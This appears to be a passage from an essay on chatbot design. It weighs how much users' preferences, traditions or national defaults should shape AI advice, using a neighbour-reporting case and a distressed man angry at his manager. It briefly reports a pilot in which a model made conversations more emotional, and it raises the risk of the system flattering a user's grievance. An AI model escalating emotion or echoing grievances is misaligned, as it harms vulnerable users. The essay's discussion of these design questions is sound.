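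A defender of user choice can answer that it leaves room for tradition. A user can ask for advice that follows her church's teaching or puts her parents' wishes first, and a congregation could publish settings for its members. A national default gives a dissenter in that congregation no comparable way to choose different advice. In all four countries of Meta's forum, most participants wanted users to have some control over how a chatbot behaves, so this wish is not limited to one country.

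This answer is good but incomplete. Choosing a tradition from a menu is different from following it because it has authority over you, and the option to leave may weaken communities that depend on people staying. The four countries also don't represent the world. A provider that defers to users is therefore taking a side and should defend it openly. Its best argument is that a wrong setting is easier to correct when the user can change it than when a government or company has to.

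### What a user's preference can settle

The user's preference can determine most of the answer to the question about the neighbour. Someone who asks only for the procedure can get it without a lecture, and someone whose family suffered from informers can ask for help in approaching the neighbour instead. If the user hasn't stated a preference, an Overton-style answer is a sensible default because it gives the main options and lets the user decide. The system should still mention the local rule on earnings once, even to a user who wants only the procedure, because it takes a few seconds to read and could spare the neighbour an investigation.

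The man who writes about his manager can also ask for a blunt or a gentle tone, and say whether he would rather talk to a doctor or a friend. He could agree in advance that the company may contact his brother if he seems to be in danger of hurting somebody. But if he wants the system to agree that his manager ruined his life, it shouldn't simply do so. Remembering earlier conversations full of his grievance may make it more likely to agree. Designers also have to watch how a chatbot handles strong feelings. In a pilot for the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model make some conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions to prevent this.

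The man can't decide whether the company may report him, because people planning an attack would have the strongest reason to turn reporting off. The company couldn't solve this by treating that choice as suspicious, because most people who made it would be harmless and just value their privacy. And even if the man is sincere and calm when he chooses, he can't accept a risk to his manager's life on her behalf.
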